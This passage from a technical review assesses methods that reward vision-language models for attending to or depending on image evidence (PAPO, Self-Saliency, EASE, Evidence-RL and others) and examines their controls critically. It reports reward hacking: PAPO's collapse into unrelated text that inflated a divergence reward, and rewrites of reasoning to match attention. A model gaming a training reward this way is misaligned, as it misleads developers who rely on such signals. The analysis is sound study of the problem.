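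The researchers conclude that the reward must reflect the model's real attention to help. But the noisy versions also scored far below the version with no attention reward, which reached 0.107, so the control shows only that a noisy reward does harm. The evidence that the real reward helps is still the small difference between 0.107 without it and 0.115 with it, with standard deviations of 0.023 and 0.013.

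The harm may come from problems where all eight responses are wrong but correctly formatted. Their rewards then differ only in the attention term, so noise partly decides which responses training reinforces. Random rewards are not always this damaging, and some models have improved at mathematics when trained with them.

The other control kept the real attention map but replaced the foreground mask with random patches, chosen separately for each image and kept the same for every response to it. Pooled accuracy was 0.121 with a random mask of the same area as the real foreground, and 0.115, 0.114 and 0.115 with masks covering 10%, 25% and 50% of the patches. Rewarding attention to the drawing was therefore no better than rewarding attention to arbitrary patches. Researchers had seen the same pattern in older work on visual question answering.

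The improvement on spatial relations isn't evidence that the drawing helped either. Accuracy on those questions was 0.135 with the real mask, 0.102 with the random mask of equal area and 0.105 with the 10% mask. The larger random masks, which had one run each, matched or exceeded the real mask, at 0.135 and 0.143.

A response whose attention is spread evenly over the image will score well under almost any random mask, because the average of the rescaled map over randomly chosen patches is usually close to its average over the whole image. This contradicts the paper's statement that a model could exploit a random mask only by attending to the chosen region. This property of the formula may also explain why the random masks were harmless and the noise was not. With a random mask, the reward is still a stable function of the model's attention, even though it carries no information about which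 part of the image matters.

The control runs also combined the rewards differently from the main experiment. They gave the accuracy and attention rewards only to responses in the required format, whereas the paper describes the main runs as adding the rewards. This format requirement can't by itself explain the damage in the noise runs, because the random-mask runs had the same requirement and their accuracy did not fall. Every control run kept the accuracy reward, so these runs don't show whether the choice of region would matter without it.

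### A reported success with no answer reward

A more favourable result comes from Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Really See It*, who trained models with a format reward and an attention reward and found that they improved at least as much as models trained on correct answers. Their attention reward targets a particular object in the image. If a is the average attention per image token inside the object's box, and v is the average over all image tokens, the reward is

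r = tanh(log(a/v))

If x = a/v, the reward is (x² − 1)/(x² + 1). It is 0 if the object gets average attention, 0.6 if it gets twice the average, and 0.8 if it gets three times the average. Paying more attention to the whole image doesn't change the reward, because a and v rise together. The researchers compute the reward from the 30% of generated tokens where the model was least certain what to write next.

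The training data contained about 16,000 questions about photographs and 4,000 about charts and similar figures. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks covering general image questions, mathematics and charts.

| Rewards used in training | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 59.64 | 50.49 |
| Format and accuracy | 60.92 | 53.32 |
| Format and attention | 63.96 | 53.77 |
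| Format, accuracy and attention | 64.27 | 54.10 |

On Qwen, the version trained on format and attention rewards scored 4.32 points above the untrained model, and adding attention to the format and accuracy rewards raised the average by 3.35 points. On InternVL, the three trained versions are within 0.8 points of each other. The study has no version trained on format alone, and on InternVL such a version might have done just as well. Ou and colleagues also don't report how much scores vary between runs. The attention-trained Qwen model averages 65.70 in their main results but 63.96 in the table above. They don't explain the difference, which is larger than the gain they attribute to the accuracy reward on Qwen.

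Correct answers also entered the training through the region labels. The researchers extracted the target object's name from each question and its reference answer, then matched the name to a box in the image. If a question asks what is on the table and the answer is "a lamp", the box goes around the lamp, so the reward teaches the model to look at the answer. The reward does not check what the model writes, but the method as described still needs reference answers.

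The gains only partly fit the idea that the models learned to look in the right place. Qwen's score on MME-RealWorld, which uses large, cluttered images, rose from 56.23 to 62.85. But on V*, the test of finding small details, Qwen improved only from 81.15 to 82.20, and InternVL fell from 73.82 to 72.77. Qwen's largest gain, from 52.64 to 64.83, was on We-Math, a test of visual mathematics, although the training data contained no mathematics datasets. Ou and colleagues suggest that Qwen already had the mathematical skill and had been misreading the diagrams. If so, Qwen met one of the conditions for evidence use to stand in for correctness, a condition the physics models probably did not meet.

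Some of the improvement Ou and colleagues found could also be the model recovering performance that their test set-up had suppressed, for instance by producing answers in a form that the marking could read. They measured the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B at 81.15 on V* and 62.60 on MMStar, a test whose questions require the image. Attention training raised these scores to 82.20 and 65.27, but other researchers measured higher scores without it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attend to Evidence*, measured the untrained model at 86.4 on V*, and Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, measured it at 67.3 on MMStar. Prompts and marking rules differ between studies, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

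The result also depended heavily on which tokens counted towards the reward. When Ou and colleagues used all tokens instead of the least certain 30%, Qwen's average fell from 63.96 to 60.51, slightly below the version trained on accuracy. With the least certain 20%, Qwen scored 17.80 on MathVision, another mathematics test, down from 22.20 before training. A developer with no correct answers would have no benchmark scores for choosing between these settings.

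### Partial tests that keep the answer reward

Other experiments change the attention term or its gate but still reward correct answers. They can show whether adding the attention term to an outcome reward helps, or whether applying it to wrong answers does harm, but not what the term would do alone.

Tian and colleagues developed VAPO to stop models from losing track of the image during long reasoning. GPT-5 writes twenty short statements about each training image, half of them false, without seeing the question. The researchers insert these statements into the model's reasoning and ask it whether each is true. If the model's final answer is correct, it also receives a perception reward based on the share of statements it judged correctly, with later statements counting more.

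In one test, Tian and colleagues replaced the perception reward with an attention reward, the average share of attention on the whole image. The average score on six benchmarks was 51.6 with plain GRPO, 51.8 with the attention reward and 56.0 with the perception reward. The attention reward lowered scores on two geometry and mathematics tests and raised them slightly on the other four. The researchers suggest that more attention to an image does not mean better use of it, and that continually increasing attention may disrupt what the model has already learned.

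The reward's small size may be part of the reason. The share of attention on the image was usually between 0 and 0.3, and the perception reward had a weight of 0.1. If the attention reward kept that weight, as the description implies, it added at most about 0.03 to a response, while a correct answer was worth 1. It would barely have affected the advantages in a group with both right and wrong answers, and would have mattered most in groups where every answer was correct. This test therefore shows that a weak, untargeted attention reward adds almost nothing to an answer reward. A stronger or more targeted one might behave differently.

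Jian, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a small benefit from a similar reward in *Look Again, Think Slowly*. The reward was the attention to the image in the second half of a response divided by the attention to it in the first half, and it was given only when the answer was correct. Adding it raised their seven-billion-parameter model's scores on five benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.8 points. A model could also increase this ratio by attending less to the image in the first half, so a rising reward does not necessarily mean better use of the image.

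Hu and colleagues tested whether attention training should be limited to correct answers. Their method, EASE, trains on an outcome reward using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and adds a differentiable loss that penalises attention outside the regions supporting the answer. Normally, this loss applies only to responses with correct answers. On a four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, EASE averaged 81.8 on three benchmarks, compared with 79.6 for DAPO alone. When the researchers applied the loss to all responses, the average dropped to 78.4. Including wrong answers therefore more than cancelled the loss's benefit, even though the target regions and outcome reward were unchanged.

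A larger amount of attention training does not by itself explain the drop. The loss is averaged over the responses it covers, so covering more of them does not make it stronger, and 92.3% of the groups already contained at least one correct response. Hu and colleagues argue that wrong responses are unreliable examples of how text should relate to evidence. For example, if a response describes a red car as blue, the ungated loss trains the model to attend to the car while writing "blue". However, the paper reports only one score per variant and no variation between runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

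The location of the target mattered a great deal in EASE, unlike in the physics experiments. Placing the boxes randomly lowered the average to 76.2, well below DAPO alone, while slightly shifting half of them lowered it only to 81.2. EASE's loss acts directly on the attention weights, so a misplaced target pulls attention away from the evidence. The reward in the physics experiments only made some responses more likely than others, and its formula barely penalized attention outside the mask. EASE's boxes, like those of Ou and colleagues, came from a process that had access to the correct answers.

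Hu and colleagues also tested whether training changed how much the model relied on the evidence. On 1,000 held-out questions, hiding the annotated regions reduced the DAPO model's accuracy from 79.0% to 19.6% and the EASE model's from 82.3% to 10.9%. Hiding equally large regions elsewhere reduced accuracy only to 73.4% and 76.1%, respectively. The EASE model therefore depended more on the annotated evidence. But when they left the image intact and suppressed attention to the evidence in the one layer that EASE trains, its accuracy fell only to 74.4%. Most of the information evidently reached the answer by other routes, which the attention loss did not measure.

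Removing a gate did not always hurt performance. Tian and colleagues gradually extended VAPO's perception reward to responses with wrong answers, until the gate was gone. In this smaller experiment, with 5,000 training questions, the average was 52.3 without the gate and 52.5 with it, compared with 49.0 for plain GRPO. The accuracy reward stayed in place, with ten times the weight of the perception reward. The perception reward also has its own answer key, because GPT-5 labels each statement true or false. People who checked a sample agreed with about 97% of the labels. A response with a wrong final answer could therefore earn the perception reward only by getting other facts about the image right, whereas EASE's ungated loss did not check anything the model wrote. When the model in training wrote the statements instead of GPT-5, the average was still 51.9, though most of the reward still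 came from correct final answers.

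## Whether the rewarded region matters and what training changes

Researchers trained visual question answering systems to rely on the relevant part of an image long before anyone rewarded a reasoning model's attention. Two methods from 2019, HINT and SCR, raised accuracy by eight to ten points on a difficult test, apparently because the models had learned to use the relevant region. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this explanation by retraining the models with both methods but the wrong regions.

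### Wrong regions in older models

HINT and SCR both train on correct answers and add a penalty based on sensitivity, which is how much an answer's probability changes when one region's features change slightly. HINT penalises the model if its sensitivities rank the regions differently from the way people rank them. SCR penalises it if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one, or if the region that most influences the correct answer influences a wrong answer even more. These penalties are closer to a dependence reward than to an attention reward, because sensitivity measures a region's effect on the answer.

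The test was VQA-CPv2, whose creators arranged the questions so that the most common answers in training differ from those in the test. If most "how many" questions in training had the answer "two", most in the test would have a different one. A model that relies on the common training answers therefore scores poorly. The standard model of the time, UpDn, scored 40.1% without either penalty. Shrestha and colleagues then added the penalties with four kinds of region, averaging five runs for each.

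| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant (people's importance scores inverted) | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed for the whole of training | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The choice of region changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, while adding a penalty raised it by about eight or nine points. The variants of each method also got mostly the same questions right. Any two of them agreed on at least 89% of the test, while a variant and the original UpDn agreed on 81% to 86%.

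Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularization, meaning anything in training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. They argue that the penalties interfered with learning the usual answers, which helps on a test where those answers are wrong. Accuracy on the training questions did fall, from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. Both methods also lowered validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% on VQAv2, an ordinary dataset where the usual answers stay the same.

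They then tested this explanation by dropping the regions and using a penalty that pushes the model's scores for all answers, including the correct one, towards zero. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 to 48.9%, about the level reached with the human annotations.

Training with the relevant regions had some effect on which regions the models used. The most influential region was among the three most relevant for 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's, and these shares were lower for the other variants. The models' grounding improved a little, but accuracy did not visibly change.

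### How far later work answers the criticism

Shrestha and colleagues showed that two particular methods did not need the right regions, but a better method might. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) developed a better method, *VisFIS*, and repeated the random-region control. VisFIS aligns the model's sensitivities with people's judgements. It also trains the model to answer correctly from the important regions alone, and to be uncertain when it has only the unimportant ones. It improved accuracy, by up to 4.7 points on one test with shifted answers, and the improvement disappeared with random regions. However, much of the method works by changing the input, and training the model to answer from the important regions alone requires the correct answer. Ying and colleagues also tried supervising attention weights, but dropped this after early experiments suggested that it was ineffective.

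*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) gives a more direct reply. The older models receive a list of objects from a separate detector instead of the image itself, and the detector often misses or misidentifies objects. In the GQA dataset, only 30% of the training questions came with all the information needed to answer them. If the detector has labelled a cow as a horse, training the model to rely on that object teaches it nothing useful about cows. The usual method of choosing relevant objects by their position in the image added to the problem, because more than half of the objects it selected were irrelevant.

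Reich and Schultz corrected the training inputs by adding missing objects and fixing wrong labels. They also matched relevant objects by content as well as position, and tested on questions for which the detector had found everything needed. The table gives UpDn's accuracy on those questions when the usual answers differ from those in training. AttAlign aligns attention weights with the relevant objects.

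| Method | Original inputs | Corrected inputs, matched by position | Corrected inputs, matched by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| No region guidance | 55.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 56.1 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| AttAlign | 55.3 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 66.4 | 68.8 |

Region guidance helped more once the inputs were corrected, and AttAlign went from slightly harmful to a gain of 3.6 points. The older experiments therefore don't justify concluding that attention training can't work. But correcting the inputs without any guidance added 6.6 points, more than any of the methods added beyond that.

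HINT and SCR, the methods that Shrestha and colleagues had criticised, each gained less than two points, and SCR kept most of its gain with the less accurate position matching. On LXMERT, a stronger model, HINT lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, SCR barely changed it, and VisFIS raised it by 2.8. Reich and Schultz did not train with random or irrelevant regions on the corrected inputs, so regularization could still explain the smaller gains.

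The correction also didn't help consistently on VQA-HAT, the dataset of human attention maps that HINT originally used for guidance. VisFIS raised the share of well-grounded responses on the shifted questions from 8% to 19%, but accuracy stayed at 28.6%. Reich and Schultz cite sparse image annotations and questions that depend more on common sense, and they recommend GQA for this kind of analysis.

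The reply therefore shows that accurate regions can improve accuracy when the input contains the evidence. It doesn't overturn the finding about HINT and SCR on VQA-CPv2, which the same researchers, Reich and Schultz (2024), accept in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*. They also found that many questions in such tests don't require grounding. On VQA-CPv2, UpDn answered 36% of questions correctly with poor grounding and 14% with good grounding. A model can score higher on such a test by losing its old habits, so a higher score doesn't necessarily show that it uses the image.

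### Self-Saliency and the reasoning it rewrites

Results from recent experiments with reasoning models are just as mixed. Random masks did no worse than real ones on Lilienthal and colleagues' physics problems, but random boxes did considerable harm in EASE. In *Evidence-RL*, a random object box cut the average evidence score from 0.268 to 0.015, though that comparison measures the reward and not the trained model.

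Self-Saliency, the method of Berger and colleagues, takes its regions from the model's own reasoning. If the model writes "there is a red car on the left", a separate detector finds the car, and the reward compares the attention on it with the attention elsewhere:

φ = (average attention per patch in the named region) / (highest attention on any patch)

Berger and colleagues' trained model averaged 64.3 across 25 benchmarks, compared with 63.5 for a model trained the same way but without the saliency reward. Both started from a model that scored 62.7. The gain was uneven. Accuracy rose from 79.6 to 82.7 on V*, a test of small details, but fell from 57.1 to 55.7 on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and invented content. The original model, before any of this training, had scored higher on both tests, with 84.3 on V* and 63.2 on HallusionBench.

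Training mostly changed what the model wrote to suit its existing attention, rather than teaching it to look at what it was describing. Berger and colleagues ran the models from before and after reinforcement learning on the same 200 pieces of reasoning. The share of image attention on the named regions was 0.462 both times in the two rewarded heads, and rose only from 0.612 to 0.621 across the whole layer. The model's own responses, however, shrank from 230 to 150 tokens and described larger regions after training.

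The score can also rise through changes that involve neither the text nor the named object. In all four vision-language models that Berger and colleagues examined, attention was concentrated around the border of the image and peaked in a corner, while the regions people marked as relevant were mostly nearer the centre. Suppose the patches showing a car receive one unit of attention each and a corner patch receives six. The score is 1/6. If the corner drops to three units and the other three go elsewhere on the border, the score doubles to 1/3, although the car receives no more attention. After training, attention in the rewarded heads had moved mainly from the corners to the rest of the border, and only a little towards the centre.

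Berger and colleagues controlled for this border effect by replacing the named regions with a fixed rectangle in the centre of the image, which would reward a model for moving attention away from the corners whatever it was describing. The average was 63.4, no better than without a saliency reward. Boxes around the objects named in the question gave 63.3. Drawing attention away from the border is therefore not enough to produce the gain.

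However, these controls don't prove that attention to the right object produced the improvement. Neither the central rectangle nor the question's objects depend on what the model writes, so both controls also remove the incentive to write about regions that already receive attention. The improvement might instead come from shorter, more concrete reasoning.

Another variant kept the regions from the reasoning but divided by the average attention on the image instead of the maximum. Ou and colleagues used the same ratio in their attention reward. The variant scored 63.2, again no better than training without a saliency reward. The gain seems to need both the regions from the reasoning and the division by the maximum, or else it is partly chance. The paper's error bars cover the choice of test questions but not the variation between training runs, which could account for a difference of 0.8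 points.

The same study retrained EASE, Hu and colleagues' method, on different data. EASE again beat its baseline, by 2.5 points on natural images, but the baseline had become slightly worse than the model both started from. Some of EASE's apparent benefit therefore came from avoiding that decline.

Berger and colleagues included two rewards for correct answers in every reinforcement learning run, one for an exact match and one from a language model acting as judge. The experiment therefore can't show whether the saliency reward would improve anything without them. The fixed-text result gives some reason to doubt that it would, since a model trained with no answer check could keep raising its score by describing whatever already had its attention.

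### Attention after ordinary outcome training

Even if rewarding attention mostly changes the text, rewarding results might still change attention. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a three-billion-parameter model in four game-like environments, with no reward for evidence use. In FrozenLake, for example, the model sees a map of a frozen lake and must reach a goal without falling into a hole. It receives 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, apart from a small penalty for badly formatted responses. Training raised its success rate from 16% to 78%.

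The researchers also asked the model questions not used in training, such as how many holes a map contained. Its accuracy on these questions improved in all four environments, by up to about 11 percentage points. Training the model to imitate 2,400 expert games per environment did not improve this accuracy.

To find where the improvement arose, Zhang and colleagues trained probes at several points in the model to answer the same questions from its activations. In FrozenLake, the accuracy of a probe on the vision encoder, which turns the image into tokens, stayed between 66% and 69% throughout training. The accuracy of a probe halfway through the language model rose from 81% to 92%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the encoder probe stayed between 21% and 24%, while the middle-layer probe rose from 48% to 64%. The title's claim that training did not teach the model "how to perceive" therefore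 applies to the encoder, but the model did get better at representing the picture's contents after that stage.

Attention to the image also increased slightly. The average image token received 0.340 times the average attention across all tokens before training and 0.358 times afterwards. Text tokens still received about 2.7 times the average.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much this shift matters by imitating it in the untrained model. They left the model's parameters unchanged and added a constant λ to the attention score of every image token in the later layers, just before the model converts scores into attention weights. This multiplies the weight of each image token by e^λ relative to the text. If the image had 20% of the attention, a λ of 1 would raise its share to about 40%.

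| Questions about | No change | More attention to image | More attention to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 28.9 | 33.9 | 23.3 |
| EzPoints (card arithmetic) | 82.2 | 83.3 | 77.8 |
| Sokoban | 25.0 | 27.9 | 24.3 |
| Navigation (indoor scenes) | 78.8 | 80.5 | 78.8 |

Applying the fixed bias without any training recovered part of the gain that training produced. The effects are small in absolute terms. Given the test set sizes, the improvements in the first three rows amount to nine, two and four more correct answers. Still, all four results moved in the same direction, and the bias towards text never helped.

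This is evidence that the untrained model was underusing its image tokens, but it is weaker evidence about how reinforcement learning helped. The bias raises attention to the whole image equally, so it can't test whether training taught the model which parts of the image to attend to. It may also change attention much more than reinforcement learning does. When Zhang and colleagues trained the bias on Sokoban questions, relative attention to the image rose by 54%, compared with about 5% over the whole of reinforcement learning. Adding the fixed bias to the FrozenLake models already trained with reinforcement learning improved them by another 4 to 8 points. If training had worked mainly by correcting the balance between image and text, the added bias should have helped less.

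### When the task makes looking necessary

The agents in these games had to use the image because the map changed between games. Ye and colleagues built their training data around the same requirement. In their plots of labelled points, the model has to find the right point, a skill they call "discovery", before it can read the coordinate. Training with an ordinary outcome reward raised discovery accuracy on the most crowded plots from 0.425 to 0.875. Accuracy was zero when grey canvases replaced the test images.

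Without a picture, the model scored zero because it answered "0" to every question, and none of the points could have that value, so it couldn't be right even by luck. The score shows that the model had found no way to answer from the question alone, but it doesn't show that the images taught the skill, so the researchers also trained on grey canvases.

That control had a limitation of its own. The starting model answered only about 0.3% of the training questions correctly without images. With five responses per question, the probability that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

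1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

where p is the chance that one response is correct. For p = 0.003 this is about 1.5%, compared with 83% for p = 0.3. Training on grey canvases thus provided almost no information about correctness, and a model could hardly have learned much from it. The experiment with captions that gave away the answers is more telling, because there the model earned nearly the full correctness reward and still learned much less about finding points.

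Ye and colleagues propose training on questions that the model needs the image to answer and that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. A developer can check both conditions before training by sampling answers with and without the image. In the study's data, 93% of the questions met both. The vision encoder was frozen throughout, so all the improvement came from how the language model used the same image tokens. This agrees with the results of Zhang and colleagues' probes.

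The model also improved on some questions it had not practised. On the same crowded plots, its accuracy at reading a named point rose from 0.62 to 0.95. On a separately built set of paired plots, the share of pairs with both answers right rose from 77% to 95%. The improvement did not extend to plots in another visual style, where an arrow marked the point and the share stayed within about five percentage points of 67%.

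Training only on the artificial plots also lowered accuracy on ordinary image questions, from 0.509 to 0.419 after 30 steps. A mixture with one third artificial plots avoided this drop, with an accuracy of 0.519, and still achieved over 80% of the gain in discovery. Training only on ordinary questions raised accuracy on them to 0.548 but did not change discovery.

These results weaken the case for an attention reward when a developer has correct answers. Changing a third of the training questions raised discovery accuracy by 27.5 percentage points without labeling regions, choosing attention heads or adding a term that a model could exploit. Self-Saliency's gain of 0.8 points is on a different scale and a much broader set of tests, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But the original problem with outcome rewards was that a habitual answer gets the same reward as a careful one,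 and the artificial plots address this by making the habitual answer wrong.

An attention reward is easier to justify where nobody can build such questions. Ye and colleagues could build them because a program drew each plot, so the answer was known. In half of their training prompts, the model also had to name the point it needed to find, which provided a separate correctness signal for that step. Photographs don't come with known answers, and editing them so that habitual answers are wrong takes work. For a task with no known answers, the method can't be applied directly, and a developer would have to hope that the habit of looking carries over from artificial tasks. The small change on plots in another style suggests that it may not carry over far.

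## Rewards for answers that change when the evidence is hidden

The main methods that use a dependence reward add it to an outcome reward, and none of their studies tests it alone. The results can therefore support adding it to a reward for correct answers, but not replacing that reward with it.

### PAPO

In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) read 200 wrong answers from a three-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. They attributed 67% of them to misreading the image, such as assigning a length to the wrong side of a triangle. They designed their method, PAPO, to reduce such errors by making responses depend more on the image.

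For each response, PAPO blacks out a random 60% or so of the image patches and computes the ratio

r = P(response | full image, question) / P(response | masked image, question)

The simplest dependence reward is ln r. PAPO instead uses r − ln r − 1 as an estimate of the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. It adds this term, with a weight of 0.01 or 0.02, directly to the objective that training maximises. The term is therefore left out of GRPO's comparison of responses within a group and applies to every response, right or wrong. It needs no region labels or answer key, but the accuracy reward used alongside it needs an answer key.

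If the training code follows the printed formula, a few tokens with extreme ratios can dominate the term. If a model gives "six" a probability of 0.6 with the full image and 0.06 with the masked one, the ratio r is 10 and the term is 6.7. At r = 100, the logarithm only doubles, but the term rises to 94.4. A token that becomes ten times *more* probable when the image is masked has r = 0.1 and scores 1.4, while a token that the mask doesn't affect scores 0. The standard estimator puts the masked probability in the numerator and would give the token with r = 100 only 3.6.

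PAPO's reported gains range from 4.4% to 17.5% of the baseline's score. The table gives the average scores, along with two kinds of control from the paper's appendix. The reference penalty is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the entropy penalty discourages the model from spreading its probability over many next tokens.

| Training method and model size | Without PAPO | With PAPO |
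|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 3B | 47.9 | 49.9 |
| GRPO, 7B | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| GRPO without the reference penalty, 3B | 50.2 | 53.2 |
| GRPO without the reference penalty, 7B | 61.3 | 61.5 |
| DAPO, 3B | 52.4 | 55.2 |
| DAPO, 7B | 55.0 | 63.2 |
| DAPO with an entropy penalty, 7B | 62.3 | 63.2 |

The 17.5% gain comes from the 7B model trained with DAPO, where the baseline broke down late in training. Adding an entropy penalty to the baseline recovers most of that loss without PAPO, and PAPO's gain shrinks from 8.2 points to 0.9. With GRPO, removing the reference penalty helped the 7B model almost as much as PAPO did, and adding PAPO after that change gained only 0.2 points more. The smaller model gained two to three points from PAPO in every comparison. Counting accounts for about 60% of the 7B model's gain over ordinary GRPO, as its counting score rose from 73.9 to 89.8.

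Wang and colleagues also counted 30.5% fewer perception errors after training with PAPO. On 60 questions where the GRPO model had misread the image, the PAPO model answered 41% correctly. Some of that improvement would appear with any second model, because they chose questions that the GRPO model had failed.

Such a term could teach a model to use images that have nothing to do with the question. Wang and colleagues tested for this by attaching pictures of random noise to a text-only exam, and found little sign of it. PAPO scored 1.4 points above GRPO on the 3B model and 0.2 below it on the 7B model. The accuracy reward may have prevented the problem, since a model that let irrelevant images change its answers would lose reward in training.

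### How PAPO collapses

The divergence has no upper limit, and a model can raise it without reading the image any better. Wang and colleagues call this failure "KL_prcp hacking", after their name for the divergence term. It appeared when they trained the 7B model with a weight of 0.02 and no other safeguard, even though the accuracy reward was in place throughout.

The collapsed model's responses often began with the problem and then drifted into unrelated words, numbers and meaningless text. GPT-4.1-mini scored them about 18% lower than a GRPO model's responses for relevance to the question. The collapsed model's divergence also varied about 8.4 times as much from token to token. This fits the form of the reward, because a predictable word has nearly the same probability with and without the image and so gets almost no reward, while the ratio between those probabilities can be extreme for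 unlikely text.

Several measurements changed as the collapse began:

- The training reward fell, along with the perception loss. Training minimises a loss, so a drop would ordinarily mean that the divergence was growing, although the paper's text describes it as a fall in the divergence itself.
- More tokens hit the upper clipping limit, which GRPO uses to stop any one update from raising a token's probability too far.
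- Entropy rose for both the full and the masked image, meaning that the model was becoming less certain of its next word.

Larger models, higher weights and heavier masking all made collapse more likely. A weight of 0.02 caused the 7B model to collapse but not the 3B model. At 0.04 the 3B model collapsed too, with an average of 34.4 compared with 47.9 for plain GRPO, and no entropy penalty prevented it. Blacking out the whole image caused faster collapse than masking 60% of it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a completely black image encourages the model to attend to the picture regardless of what it contains.

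They tried four remedies on the 7B model. Three prevented the collapse: a stronger reference penalty (average score 60.4), an entropy penalty on predictions from the full image (61.1), and entropy penalties on predictions from both images (61.7). An entropy penalty on predictions from the masked image alone only delayed it. The three successful remedies restrain the model's output on the full image, where the unrelated text appeared, but they don't make the divergence a better measure of reading.

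A developer who looked only at the benchmark average could easily miss the failure. With a weaker version of the double entropy penalty, the 7B model still collapsed late in training, which was visible in the training curves. But its benchmark average was 59.4, above the 58.8 of plain GRPO, and its counting score of 92.5 was the best of any version in that comparison.

Another way to contain the bonus is to limit its size. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) hid only the box containing the relevant object, ranked the responses in each group by how much their predictions changed, and turned the ranks into bonuses between −0.10 and +0.10. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, so a wrong answer can't score above a right one. But when all eight responses are wrong, the bonus alone determines the advantages, and the top-ranked response gets an advantage of about +1.5. The score for prediction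 change also sums over tokens, which favours longer responses.

Zhu and colleagues tested the result on pairs of images with the same question, edited so that the right answer differs. The model answered both correctly in 12.2% of pairs with an accuracy reward and 13.7% with the bonus added. On pairs where the edit changed a rule in the picture, such as the position of a mirror, the share fell from 15.4% to 14.4%. They attribute this drop to the boxes, which mark objects but not rules. The experiment used one model and one run, and they acknowledge that much longer training could still inflate the score with unrelated tokens.

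In *VES-RFT*, Hou, Li and colleagues instead reward a change in the model's uncertainty, comparing its entropy with and without the image. They also check automatically that the objects a response mentions appear in the image. This check needs no human labels, but it still tests correctness.

### Comparing one region with others

PAPO's mask covers most of the image, so a high score shows that something in the picture mattered but doesn't show that the wheels did. *Evidence-RL* tests one region at a time. It takes the box around the relevant object from COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. After the vision encoder has processed the picture, *Evidence-RL* replaces the image tokens inside that box with the average of the neighbouring tokens. This removes what is specific to the region and leaves every other token unchanged.

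The method computes the drop in the log probability of the model's answer, and repeats the procedure for three control areas of the same size elsewhere in the picture. If s_ev is the drop for the evidence region and s_con stands for the drops for the controls, the evidence margin is

m = tanh[(s_ev − mean of s_con) / (standard deviation of s_con + ε)]

where tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1 and ε prevents division by zero. If hiding any part of the image disturbs the answer equally, m is about zero.

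Suppose hiding the wheels lowers the log probability of "six" by 2.3, and hiding each of three control areas lowers it by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The drop for the wheels exceeds the average control drop by 2.0, which is about twelve standard deviations, so m is almost exactly 1. Now suppose a model answers "four" from habit. Hiding the wheels lowers the log probability of "four" by only 0.06, and hiding the controls lowers it by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The difference is now only 0.04, but that is still about five standard deviations, so m is again almost 1 unless ε is large. With only three controls, an answer that barely depends on the wheels can therefore get almost the highest possible margin.

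The training reward combines the margin with a correctness score R_ans:

R = R_ans × g(m) + 0.1m, where g(m) = ½[1 + tanh(m / 0.2)]

The factor g rises steeply from 0 to 1 as the margin passes through zero. The table shows the reward for a correct answer (R_ans = 1) and a wrong one (R_ans = 0). The method caps rewards at 1.

| Evidence margin m | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
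| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| −0.2 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.5 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| −1.0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

*Evidence-RL* states that correctness remains the dominant driver of training. This is true for positive margins, since every correct answer earns at least 0.5 and no wrong answer earns more than 0.1. It is not true for negative margins, which can remove nearly all of a correct answer's reward. A correct answer with a margin of −0.5 earns less than a wrong answer with a margin of zero, so GRPO would favour the wrong one. In the paper's check on counting questions, hiding the evidence region had a larger effect than hiding the controls in only 63.4% of cases, so negative margins are not rare.

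The correctness score combines two scores computed from log probabilities, one for the final answer (weighted 0.3) and one for the whole response (weighted 0.7), rather than simply checking the answer against a key.

In an example from the paper, two responses answer "4" to a question about a car's wheels. The first reasons that a sedan has two wheels at the front and two at the back, and earns 0.11. The second lists one front wheel, two rear wheels and a spare, and earns 0.78 because it used the picture, as intended. But if this is an ordinary car with one front wheel out of view, the second response reached the right number by adding the spare to three road wheels. Its answer would still depend just as strongly on the visible wheels, and it would also pass the correctness check.

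### The matched comparison and its baseline

To isolate the effect of the evidence margin, the researchers trained several versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on the same 15,314 questions for 2,000 steps each. They rewarded one version only for correct answers. They also retrained PAPO and VPPO, a method that concentrates training on image-dependent tokens.

| Test | Untrained | Correctness only | PAPO, retrained | *Evidence-RL* |
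|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench (counting) | 80.8 | 89.9 | 86.9 | 93.9 |
| SpatialEval (spatial relations) | 52.7 | 40.5 | 8.6 | 54.4 |
| HallusionBench (illusions, invented content) | 47.2 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 78.1 |
| VLMsAreBlind (simple visual details) | 46.4 | 72.9 | 70.0 | 73.1 |
| FREAK (pictures that defy expectation) | 10.0 | 18.7 | 19.4 | 23.1 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 80.0 | 73.4 | 14.0 | 83.8 |
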